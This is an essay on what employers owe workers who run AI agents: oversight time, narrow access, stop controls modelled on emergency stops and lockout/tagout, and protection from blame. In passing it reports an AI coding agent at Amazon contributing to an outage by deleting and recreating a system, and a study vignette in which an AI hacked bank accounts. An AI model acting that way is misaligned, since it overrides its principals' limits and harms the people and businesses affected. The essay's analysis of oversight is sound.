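# What employers owe workers who run AI systems: oversight time, limited access and protection for stopping them

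## Why employers, and not only their staff, answer for AI systems used at work

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects workers in three ways. In some workplaces it manages people by allocating their tasks, setting their shifts, scoring their performance or recommending discipline. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies already used AI or such algorithmic management. Elsewhere AI replaces people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In many jobs, people run the AI themselves. They give it tasks, check its work and answer to a manager for the result.

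What follows is about the employee who runs an AI system. She needs power over the system's decisions, because they go out under her name. A warehouse picker whose shifts are set by an algorithm needs protection against its decisions instead. The two situations can overlap, since a firm may lay off some of its staff and give the rest AI systems to run. So far, though, workers seem more commonly to run AI alongside their jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, draws on a survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 66% of the firms that used AI relied on it solely to assist with tasks, and 2% reported that it had reduced employment.

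In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking page. In finance, 29% used it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup article from November, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a summer survey of 38,375 adults, found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month.

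The share of businesses using AI is lower than the share of workers using it, partly because large firms adopt it sooner. In December 2026, Lichtenberg reported Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of US establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. The share using it had stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

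All these figures cover AI of every kind. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user, and so does one whose AI moves the company's money, but what an employer owes depends heavily on which kind of use is involved.

### What an AI agent does

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as sending a payment or changing code. It is built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A second program finds any commands in the model's output, carries them out on the company's systems and returns the results to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit that someone has set.

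An AI agent at an insurance company opens the next claim in its queue, for a ceiling ruined by a burst pipe. The claim includes a form, photographs and the builder's invoice. The agent queries the policy database for the customer's cover and excess, the part of the loss that the customer bears. It compares the invoice with the cover to work out the sum due, then sends a command to the payment system, which pays the money from the company's account. It writes a note on the file, emails the customer and opens the next claim.

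An AI agent's commands run without human review unless someone has built in a stop. Each command works only because the employer has given the agent an account with permission to use that system. If the agent didn't have permission to make payments, it would complete every step before the payment and leave a recommendation for a person to approve.

Suppose a claims handler runs four of these agents. Each settles 15 claims an hour and can issue payments without her approval. Together they settle one claim a minute, and she is responsible for all of them. One morning the insurer changes the wording of a policy, and the agents begin to pay for damage that the policy no longer covers. If she notices after two hours, up to 120 claims have already gone through. Her manager asks why she did not catch the problem sooner.

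It is a fair question to ask, but it may not be fair to ask it of her.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gave this problem its usual name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

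Her leading cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. This made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging filters that set it off and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The *Los Angeles Times* nonetheless blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

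The Air France case shows how a rule can produce the same result. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation suddenly had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. Airbus knew of the icing fault and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish explains that under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after the handover counts as the pilot's.

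Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She also did not think that crumple zones always form. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software. The public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already found the fault. When an AI system fails at work, the first account, which reaches the handler's manager the same afternoon, is the most likely to blame the handler.

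### The argument from control

When an AI system fails at work, people tend to blame the worker who was running it. The argument for employer duties is that this blame is fair only if the worker had control over what went wrong, and the employer determines whether she had that control through the workload, permissions, targets and discipline it sets. The employer must therefore either give her the conditions she needs for control or take responsibility itself.

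Each premise has something to be said against it.

People often blame the worker for a mistake made with an AI system, but it depends on the story. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in all. Participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with nothing to show which team member was at fault. When the team paired a person with an AI system, participants put 7 to 14 points more responsibility on the person, on a 100-point scale, than when it paired two people. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The explanation that best fitted the data was that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, so the human seemed to be the one who could have questioned or overridden it.

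In other studies, by contrast, people blamed the AI system. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research in which workers readily blamed AI "employees" for mistakes.

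These results can be reconciled because the cases differ. The hacking system chose a crime that its user had never asked for, while the bank employee shared a routine job with the AI and nobody could tell which of them had made the mistake. The claims handler's position is much closer to the bank employee's. The results are also all judgements about made-up cases, or opinions that had no consequences for the people giving them. An employer cannot dismiss an AI agent or give it a written warning, so any discipline after a failure has to fall on a person, whatever colleagues think of the software. Many workplaces have not decided in advance who is responsible. In a survey reported by Startups Magazine, 20% of workers said the end user answers for an agent's failure, 18% said the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said nobody or did not know. The premise therefore holds as a claim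 about risk, in that the worker is likely to be blamed.

Ordinary moral judgement suggests that blame for an accident requires control. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which blame for unintended harm depends on a person's obligation to prevent it and their capacity to do so. The handler's job description establishes the obligation, so the remaining question is whether she has the capacity. Elish's cases help to show what that involves. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, while the Air France pilots had enough information but little practice and only about four minutes. A handler with real control would be able to see what her agents were doing and would have the authority, means and time to stop them.

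*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountable people need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have that reason but lack discretion.

The best objection is that professionals accept this kind of responsibility by contract. Auditors sign accounts they could not check line by line, and surgeons answer for an operating team. They know the terms, and their salaries reflect them. On this view, a claims handler who runs an AI system is no different.

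The US rule that makes an aircraft's commander "directly responsible" for its operation also makes the commander "the final authority" over it, in the same sentence. An auditor can likewise refuse to sign. A contract that gave the handler responsibility without authority would follow only half of this professional model. Even a contract that gave both may not be enough, since Elish objects that pilots kept all the responsibility while automation took over much of the control.

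A stronger version of the objection is that some people answer for failures they could not have prevented, as when a minister resigns over a department's mistake, and we tend to think well of the practice. But those people have power over everyone else's working conditions. The handler has no such power, so if the practice supports anything here, it supports holding the insurer's management responsible. A handler who has the time, the information and a working stop control but ignores a clear warning is still at fault.

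A recent outage at Amazon's cloud business suggests how much depends on the conditions an employer sets. In December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro was involved in a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as human operators and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon introduced those safeguards only afterwards. It disputed the story, calling the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", saying that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and stressing that the event was small. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation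 by default, but that the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected".

Even if Amazon's account is entirely correct, it describes a failure of access control, which is normally an employer's job. If the engineer had widened the permissions against a clear rule, much of the blame would be the engineer's. But if the company had handed out broad permissions and required no review, the "user error" would be the company's.

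Walton (2026), a lawyer who advises employers, also treats the choice of AI tools as the company's decision. In testimony to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*, Walton says the best companies have a committee review each AI tool before launch and decide whether to proceed, modify it or reject it. Employers also set the pace of work. In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 computer-based workers, commissioned by the time-tracking company Hubstaff, 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more work after they started using AI, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026).

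Vendors have more influence than employers over how often an agent makes mistakes, so the objection that vendors should answer for those mistakes instead is partly right. They decide how the agent behaves, change it with updates and know far more about its faults than an insurer does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) observes that providers nonetheless disclaim harms further down the line, and that putting a human in the loop moves liability towards users and contractors. The Therac-25 shows that a manufacturer can be the right party to blame.

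The vendor has much less influence over what a mistake costs. The insurer decided that the agents could pay without approval, that one person would run four of them, and that they would settle 60 claims an hour. If the insurer had required a person to approve each payment, the same software would have misread the policy but produced wrong recommendations instead of wrong payments. The insurer can also bargain with the vendor or drop it, which the handler cannot do. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating limits. That seems too strong when the software has a hidden defect. Aloisi and De Stefano, writing about software that manages workers, argue more convincingly that employers should stay responsible for what they buy while vendors remain accountable for flawed systems. How employers and vendors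 then divide the legal liability is a separate matter that need not involve the handler.

### Can the worker simply decline?

One objection to holding employers responsible is that a worker who keeps using a tool she cannot control may have chosen the risk. Some workers do refuse. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers and executives by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The figure deserves some caution because Writer sells AI agents and has an interest in how companies see such resistance. Even if it is accurate, sabotage is poor evidence that workers are free to decline, since people who can refuse openly have little need to undermine a rollout in secret.

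The claims handler has little real choice about switching off her AI agents. If her target assumes she is running four, she will miss it if she switches them off, so whoever sets the target has made the decision for her.

The objection is stronger where workers bring in AI on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it, and in the survey reported by Startups Magazine, 26% of organisations let employees create agents without management approval. A worker who secretly connects an agent to the payment system, against a rule she knows, has taken control of the risk and should answer for it. An employer with no rule has less reason to complain, and there may be many such employers, since only 26% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

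So the argument survives with limits. It does not say that employers are always to blame, and it leaves them a real choice. An insurer may run its agents with nobody watching, if the law allows it and the insurer accepts the losses as its own. What it may not do is run them that way and keep a handler on the payroll to take the blame. If it wants her to be an overseer, a worker whom it expects to catch the system's errors, it owes her the following:

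- authority to override an agent, by rejecting or replacing one of its decisions, and to interrupt it, by stopping it from taking any further action
- oversight time, meaning paid time for checking that her targets take into account
- tight limits on what the agents can reach, and access that someone can withdraw at once
- protection from retaliation, from dismissal down to a worse shift, when she stops an agent
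- a way to report faults and near misses (faults that could have caused harm but did not) without punishment
- fair access to the AI tools and the compute budget, the amount of AI use her employer allows her, that the job requires

Fair access to agents has the weakest connection to the argument, because a handler who has no agents cannot be blamed for what agents do. But the employer decides who gets them, and a handler without them can be blamed for being slow if the employer measures her against colleagues who have them.

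## What workplace safety law already requires, and where it stops

Workplace safety law has applied the argument from control for decades. An employer chooses the machines, the pace and the layout of the work, so it must make them safe and cannot hand that duty to the worker at the machine. Some of this law also covers a claims handler who runs AI agents, but it exists to protect workers, and most of the harm her agents can do falls on other people.

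### The employer's general duties

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains a catch-all rule, section 5(a)(1), which lawyers call the general duty clause. Employers must provide work and a workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, relies on the clause only where no specific standard covers the hazard. In a letter to a union safety specialist, OSHA (2003) listed the four elements of a violation:

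- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, and its own employees faced that hazard.
- The hazard was a recognised one.
- It was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

The case fails if any of these is missing. *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, an article in the magazine Safety+Health, gives this test as one reason the clause accounts for so few of OSHA's citations. With AI, recognition may be the hardest element to prove, because a system can fail in a way nobody in the trade has seen before.

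European law starts from a wider duty. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive, requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Employers must have a risk assessment that covers their choice of equipment, and when assigning a task they must consider whether the worker can do it safely. They must also consult workers about the safety and health effects of new technology and train them when they introduce it.

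These duties cover software as well as physical machines. An EU insurer that gives a claims handler four AI agents to run is introducing new technology, so it must consult her or her representatives about how this will affect her health.

Workers have safety obligations too, but the directive says these do not affect the principle of the employer's responsibility. This is close to a legal rule against moral crumple zones. However, member states may reduce an employer's responsibility for unforeseeable events beyond its control, and the principle does not by itself stop an employer from disciplining a careless worker.

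The *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), or Convention 155, is a treaty on the same subject from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. It binds the countries that ratify it. Under the convention, employers must make the workplaces, machinery, equipment and processes "under their control" safe and without risk to health, "so far as is reasonably practicable". A claims process run by agents is a process under the insurer's control. The convention also calls for duties on designers, makers and suppliers of machinery and equipment for use at work, including a duty to give information about its hazards. A vendor can therefore have duties too, but these don't reduce the employer's.

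### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank the ways of dealing with a hazard by how little they depend on people taking care. They call the ranking the hierarchy of controls, and an employer should start at the top and move down only when a stronger control is not practicable. Here it is for a metal press that can crush a hand, and for claims agents that can make wrong payments:

| Type of control | Metal press | Claims agents |
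|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy the parts ready-made and scrap the press | Give the agents no power to pay |
| Substitution | Use a less powerful press | Use a simple fixed-rule program for routine claims |
| Engineering controls | Fit a guard that keeps hands out | Set the payment system to refuse sums above a limit |
| Administrative controls | Train the operator and put up warnings | Tell the handler to check the agents' decisions |
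| Protective equipment | Issue gloves | No clear equivalent |

The Framework Directive's nine principles of prevention follow a roughly similar order, though they are not exactly this kind of ladder. They begin with avoiding risks and end with giving workers appropriate instructions. In between, employers must combat risks at source, replace the dangerous with the less dangerous, and prioritise measures that protect everyone over measures that protect one person.

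A human overseer is an administrative control. An insurer that only puts a handler in charge of its AI agents is therefore using the weakest control available for software. Many employers present human oversight as their main safeguard, but a safety engineer would ask which stronger controls they had tried first.

However, engineering controls catch only the errors that someone foresaw. When the insurer changed its policy wording and the agents went on paying under the old terms, each payment was for an ordinary sum, so no limit in the payment system would have blocked it. A handler who read the files might have noticed. Taking away the agents' power to pay would have prevented the loss, but the insurer would have given up much of the time saving it bought them for.

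So the hierarchy still leaves the overseer a job, but she should focus on the unusual cases that nobody could write a rule for. The payment system can refuse a payment of ten times the invoice without her help. If the insurer relies on her to catch simple errors like that too, she will spend most of her day on problems that a few lines of code would have stopped.

### Emergency stops

The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) requires emergency stop controls to be clearly visible to the operator, quick to reach and usable in every operating mode. They must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. If several machines work together, their stop controls must also halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

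The stop then holds until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it only permits a restart, which normally takes a separate action. A lost network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given the command.

Most of this would apply to the handler's four agents. She would have one control, always on her screen, that halts them whatever they are doing. It should act on the program that carries out the agents' commands, because a language model that receives the word "stop" as text may still produce another command. The agents should stay stopped if the software restarts overnight. The control should also halt anything they have started elsewhere, such as a batch of payments waiting to go to the bank.

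Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can create new risks. If an agent is stopped after paying a claim but before writing its note on the file, a worker who picks up the file may pay the claim again. A good stop would either let the agent finish the note or mark the claim as half done.

Stopping an AI agent can achieve less than stopping a machine. A press cannot crush anyone once it has stopped, but if agents have paid 120 claims by mistake, the handler who stops them, or somebody else, must still try to get the money back. The Machinery Regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. An agent that sends a payment in under a second is in much the same position, because stopping it can prevent only later payments.

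A press operator can also usually see that something is wrong. The handler took two hours to notice, and a faster stop button would not have helped her notice sooner. Under the regulation, emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An insurer that named its stop button as its main protection against wrong payments would contradict that principle.

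### Lockout/tagout, or who holds the key

An emergency stop does little for a mechanic who has her arm inside a machine that is already off. Her danger is that a colleague who does not know she is there will switch it on. The US rule for this situation is OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), which dates from 1989. It sets out a sequence:

1. The worker learns what kinds of energy drive the machine, how much there is and how to control it.
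2. She or the operator shuts the machine down in an orderly way.
3. She cuts it off from its energy with a device that physically blocks the flow, such as a circuit breaker or a valve.
4. She fixes a lock to that device. The lock identifies her as the person who put it there.
5. She releases or restrains any energy left in the machine, such as pressure in a pipe.
6. She verifies that the machine really is without power, and only then starts work.

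A worker who locks a machine off for servicing removes the lock herself when she has finished. If she is not available, the employer may remove it, but only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that she is not on the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact her, and ensure she knows the lock has been removed before she resumes work there. When a crew services one machine, each member puts a personal lock on a shared box or similar device, so the machine stays off until the last of them has finished.

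Compliance with OSHA's lockout/tagout rule prevents an estimated 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, according to *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147* in the trade publication ISHN. The figure is rough because nobody can count accidents that did not happen, but the rule is well established and covers about three million workers who service equipment.

The most useful part for software is a line in the definitions that excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control circuits from the devices that count as isolating a machine. Control circuits send a signal that the machine's own circuitry has to act on, whereas a breaker cuts the power whatever the circuitry does. A pause button in an agent's dashboard is a control circuit in this sense, because it works only if the agent's software responds properly. Disabling the agent's account at the payment system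 is much more like opening the breaker, because no money will move even if the agent keeps producing payment commands.

Payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet sent are like the stored energy in a machine, and someone must cancel or hold them. The handler could verify the isolation by having the agent attempt a harmless test payment and checking that it fails. If she only posts a message asking colleagues not to restart the agents, the message is equivalent to a tag. The US rule allows tags in place of locks in some circumstances, but it requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

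In a request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), OSHA considered whether the lock must be a physical one, after some employers argued that modern control circuits were as safe as breakers. It had already made one exception in April 2016, when it allowed Nucor Steel Connecticut to use an electronic system while workers ground the rolls of a rolling mill. Safety relays controlled the power, and only the employee who held a particular key could restart the machine. If a part failed, the system went into a safe mode and signalled the fault to the operators. Workers could test the system by trying to start the machine.

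OSHA accepted this because the exposed workers kept personal control of the key, could verify that the power was off, and were easy to identify before a restart. It judged the system as a whole, including how well it withstood bypass attempts, and limited the permission to that single task. An insurer could apply the same test to its own stop control by checking whether a supervisor can switch the agents back on without the handler knowing, whether the handler can confirm for herself that they are off, and what happens if the control crashes. The control would fail the test if the agents carried on after a crash.

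The lockout rule only partly supports the handler, though, because it covers servicing and maintenance but not normal production. A press operator who dislikes how the press is running may be able to stop it, but this rule gives her no right to lock it and keep the key. The handler's agents are in normal production when she stops them, and under repair once somebody starts looking for the fault. The rule is therefore a good precedent for keeping the agents off during the repair, but a poor one for giving her a veto over whether the insurer uses agents at all.

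The mechanic is also protecting her own arm, which is a strong reason to let her decide when the lock comes off. The handler is protecting customers and the insurer's money, and while her agents are off, other customers wait for their claims. A manager may be better placed to weigh that delay, so it seems reasonable to let a second person release her lock. The lockout rule has a procedure for this too, which an insurer could adapt. A named manager could restart the agents after checking the fault, but would have to tell the handler before she resumed responsibility for them.

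### A forklift with AI brakes

How much of this law applies to an AI system depends on whom the system can hurt. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a hypothetical warehouse forklift whose AI system should detect an imminent collision and brake. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.

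Safety law covers this case. A forklift that may hit a co-worker exposes an employee to serious physical harm, and barriers between trucks and walkways are a feasible remedy. In the US, the hazard counts as recognised even if nobody had recognised this particular AI failure, because everyone in warehousing knows that forklifts hit people. OSHA also has a forklift standard, which replaces the general duty clause wherever it covers the hazard. In the EU, the employer's risk assessment has to cover the braking system because it is part of the equipment the employer chose. Both laws apply even though nobody was hurt, because they address danger as well as injury.

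The law is less settled for manufacturers. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, and its maker must then meet binding requirements on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity. Machinery was one of those products until the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) took effect on 27 July 2026.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but lawmakers have to write AI requirements for Section B products into those products' own laws. The European Commission has until August 2028 to do this for machinery through a delegated act, which lets it add the requirements without redrafting the whole regulation.

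Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves machinery with no binding AI-specific rules in the meantime, and that nobody knows which safeguards will survive the transfer. Manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act while they wait, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement that already exists. They add that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

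Supporters of the change cite that duplication, and Recital 42 of the Omnibus gives the risk of overlap between the two laws as the reason for the move. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the wider package as helping companies while keeping the act's main provisions. Machinery is still regulated while the Commission works. EUROGIP (2026), a French body that follows European workplace safety policy, notes that the Machinery Regulation's existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. They become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the safety equipment maker Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Until then, manufacturers must follow the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which already requires them to assess a machine's risks and design it accordingly.

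The delay is shorter than the unions' account suggests. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, explains that the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. Forklift makers would therefore have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The unions have a stronger case about the content of the rules. The Commission could adopt weaker requirements than the AI Act's, or adopt them late, and warehouses would then be buying forklifts with less assurance about how their makers had tested the AI.

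Ståhl and Romani are also worried about the definition of a safety component. According to White & Case, the Omnibus clarified that AI which only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as one if its failure creates no health or safety risk. A braking system whose failure can kill someone should still count. But a manufacturer might argue that the AI only assists the driver because she has her own brake pedal, and narrowing the definition further would make that argument easier. The argument would also shift blame to the driver for not braking.

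None of this changes the employer's duties. A warehouse still has to assess the forklift it buys, and it can refuse to buy one that doesn't record why its brakes failed to engage.

### A hospital alarm

A hospital might use AI to filter the alarms from patients' monitors so that nurses hear only those that need a response. If the AI suppresses a real alarm and a patient dies, the outcome is far worse than the forklift's near miss. But the US general duty clause does not cover it, because the hazard threatened a patient rather than an employee.

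If the same hospital used nearly identical software to pick out calls for help from nurses whom patients are attacking, much the same fault could suppress one of those calls. An employee would then be in physical danger, and the clause might well apply.

The Framework Directive is also about workers, but one of its articles extends to danger facing other people. Employers must ensure that workers can take appropriate steps when serious and imminent danger threatens them or others and they cannot reach their superior. That would cover a nurse who bypasses the filter in an emergency. But the article refers to the technical means at her disposal, so it only weakly supports demanding a bypass that the hospital never installed.

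British law goes further. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, not to expose people they do not employ, including patients, to risks to their health or safety. Elsewhere, patients' protection comes mainly from medical law and product rules. If the filter counts as a medical device, it may also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028, because medical devices, unlike machinery, remain within the act's direct scope.

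With the filter off, nurses would hear every alarm again, most of them false, and constant interruption can wear people down. That harm falls on employees, so the Framework Directive covers it.

### An overseer worn out by checking

Psychosocial risks are dangers to health that come from how an employer organises work, such as its pace, the workload or how little say the worker has. AI oversight can create them. Suppose the insurer responds to its wrong payments by making the handler approve every payment. She now gets one a minute, all day, and nearly all are correct. After some months she sleeps badly and can no longer concentrate.

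The Framework Directive fits her case well for a text from 1989. Employers must adapt work to the individual, to alleviate "monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate" and reduce their effects on health. Convention 155 defines health to include mental elements, and requires national policies to take account of how well working time and the organisation of work suit workers' mental capacities. A companion EU directive on display screens, 90/270/EEC, requires employers to check workstations for mental stress problems. The Machinery Regulation mentions psychological stress from interacting with machines, but does not count software as machinery.

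An EU insurer would therefore have to assess how approving 60 payments an hour affects her and act on the result. The directive also calls for an assessment of the risks to particular groups of workers. Most frequent AI users told Gallup they had noticed no change in mental effort, but that would not settle whether the approvals put her at risk, because an average across all such users is weak evidence about someone with her workload.

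In the US she has much less to rely on. The general duty clause covers hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and exhaustion alone will seldom qualify. Her case would be stronger if she supervised the forklifts, because if she were tired she could miss something that injures a colleague.

Even the European rules may not give her what she needs to do the job well, because they protect her health rather than the accuracy of her checks. The insurer could move her to other work every hour and have a fresh colleague approve payments at the same rate. Both might stay healthy even though neither had time to read a file. A duty to provide oversight time has to include enough time to find the errors, which psychosocial rules do not require.

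### A claims agent that harms only customers

The insurer's agents could also make the opposite mistake and refuse claims that the policy covers. Customers would then spend the winter under damaged ceilings, or borrow money for repairs the insurer should have paid for, even though the handler is well rested and none of her colleagues is in danger.

Safety law offers customers almost no protection. The general duty clause, the Framework Directive and Convention 155 all protect workers. Section 3 of the British act also covers people who aren't employees, but only their health and safety, so it might help a customer who falls ill in a damp house but not one who only loses money. Insurance and consumer law generally give customers claims against the insurer, but they don't set how many agents one handler may run.

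The handler may suffer too, through a written warning, a lost bonus or dismissal. These losses are serious, but they are not injuries, and a safety inspector would not treat them as hazards. At most, the stress of being blamed could count as a psychosocial risk. Safety law therefore gives the least protection to the worker who best fits the moral crumple zone.

Lawmakers could extend safety law to a worker who runs AI agents that settle insurance claims. The argument from control applies to her as it does to a press operator, but the reason safety law is strict does not carry over so easily. The Framework Directive's preamble states that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". That makes sense for a factory, which may not tolerate a small rate of lost fingers, because the injury is permanent. An insurer can repay most wrongly refused claims with interest, so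 it may reasonably tolerate a small rate of such errors if the agents settle everyone else's claims faster.

The insurer would do better to borrow the methods of safety law without all of its strictness. It should assess the risk before it deploys the agents, rely on limits in the payment system more than on a handler's vigilance, and give her a stop control that nobody can quietly undo. It can then weigh the remaining errors against the cost of preventing them, as businesses do with most financial risks, as long as it does not hold those errors against her.

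## Authority to overrule or stop an AI system

A claims handler may have a good stop control on her screen but never use it because her manager has told her to ask first. A manager may also have the authority to stop a system but no means of doing so. *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on automated decisions about workers, retells how a Mr Diallo lost his job in Los Angeles. First his entry pass failed, then his logins, and his recruiter got an email saying his contract was over. The next day two people escorted him from the building. An automated system had started the process, and nobody above him could halt it. "There was nothing my manager could do about it," he recalled, and the director was just as helpless, though both presumably had the rank to keep him on.

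So authority over an AI system takes permission and working controls together, and an employer can fail to provide either one.

### What counts as authority

The handler needs the power to override single decisions and to interrupt the agents. When the agents misread the new policy wording, a handler who could only override them would have had to catch each wrong payment while the agents repeated the mistake in the next file. If the handler could only interrupt them, fixing one misread invoice would mean holding up every correct claim.

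Neither power lets her decide whether the insurer uses agents at all, or what its policies cover. Those decisions stay with management.

Some common arrangements only appear to give the handler authority. A manager may consult her about the agents but doesn't have to change anything in response. An insurer may name her in a policy document as the "human in the loop", but this gives her nothing to do until something goes wrong and someone looks up who was named.

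Signing off is harder to judge, because its power depends largely on what happens when the person refuses. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), separates constitutive oversight, in which no decision exists until a person acts, from corrective oversight, in which a person can change what the system has decided. If no payment leaves until the handler approves it, her oversight is constitutive, which appears to be the strongest power. But if a claim she refuses returns to the queue and a colleague approves it ten minutes later, or if each refusal counts against her target, her signature shows only that a person was present.

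### A test with four parts

A worker has authority to interrupt an AI system if she meets all of these conditions:

1. She knows that she may stop it.
2. She has the means to stop it.
3. She needs nobody's permission beforehand.
4. The stop holds until a person lifts it.

The first condition fails more easily than it seems. A handler who has read on a training slide that "staff should raise concerns" does not know whether she may halt four agents on a busy Monday, and most people in doubt will wait. The employer has to tell her plainly that she may, preferably with examples of when it would want her to stop them.

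Mr Diallo's manager did not meet the second condition. A handler would not meet it either if their control paused the agents' dashboard but left the agents' accounts at the payment system open.

Employers will probably resist the third condition most, since asking a manager first sounds prudent. But at one claim a minute, the insurer would make 20 more payments under the wrong terms while the handler waited 20 minutes for an answer. The handler would also be back in an advisory role. A manager can still review the stop afterwards and tell her if she was wrong.

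The fourth condition matters because companies often set their servers to restart any program that stops, on the assumption that it has crashed. As with a lockout, someone other than the handler may lift the stop, as long as the handler knows about it.

The same conditions, with small changes, apply to an override. Her replacement decision has to reach the payment system, and the agent must not reverse it the next time it opens the file.

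The easiest way to apply the test is a drill. On an ordinary working day, someone asks the handler to stop her agents, without warning her manager. The drill shows whether she knows how to stop them, how long it takes, and whether they are still off the next morning. An insurer that has never tried this doesn't know whether the handler has the authority to stop her agents or only the technical means.

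### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for workers' authority to overrule or stop a high-risk system between the company that makes it (the provider) and the employer that uses it (the deployer).

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that its product needs less.

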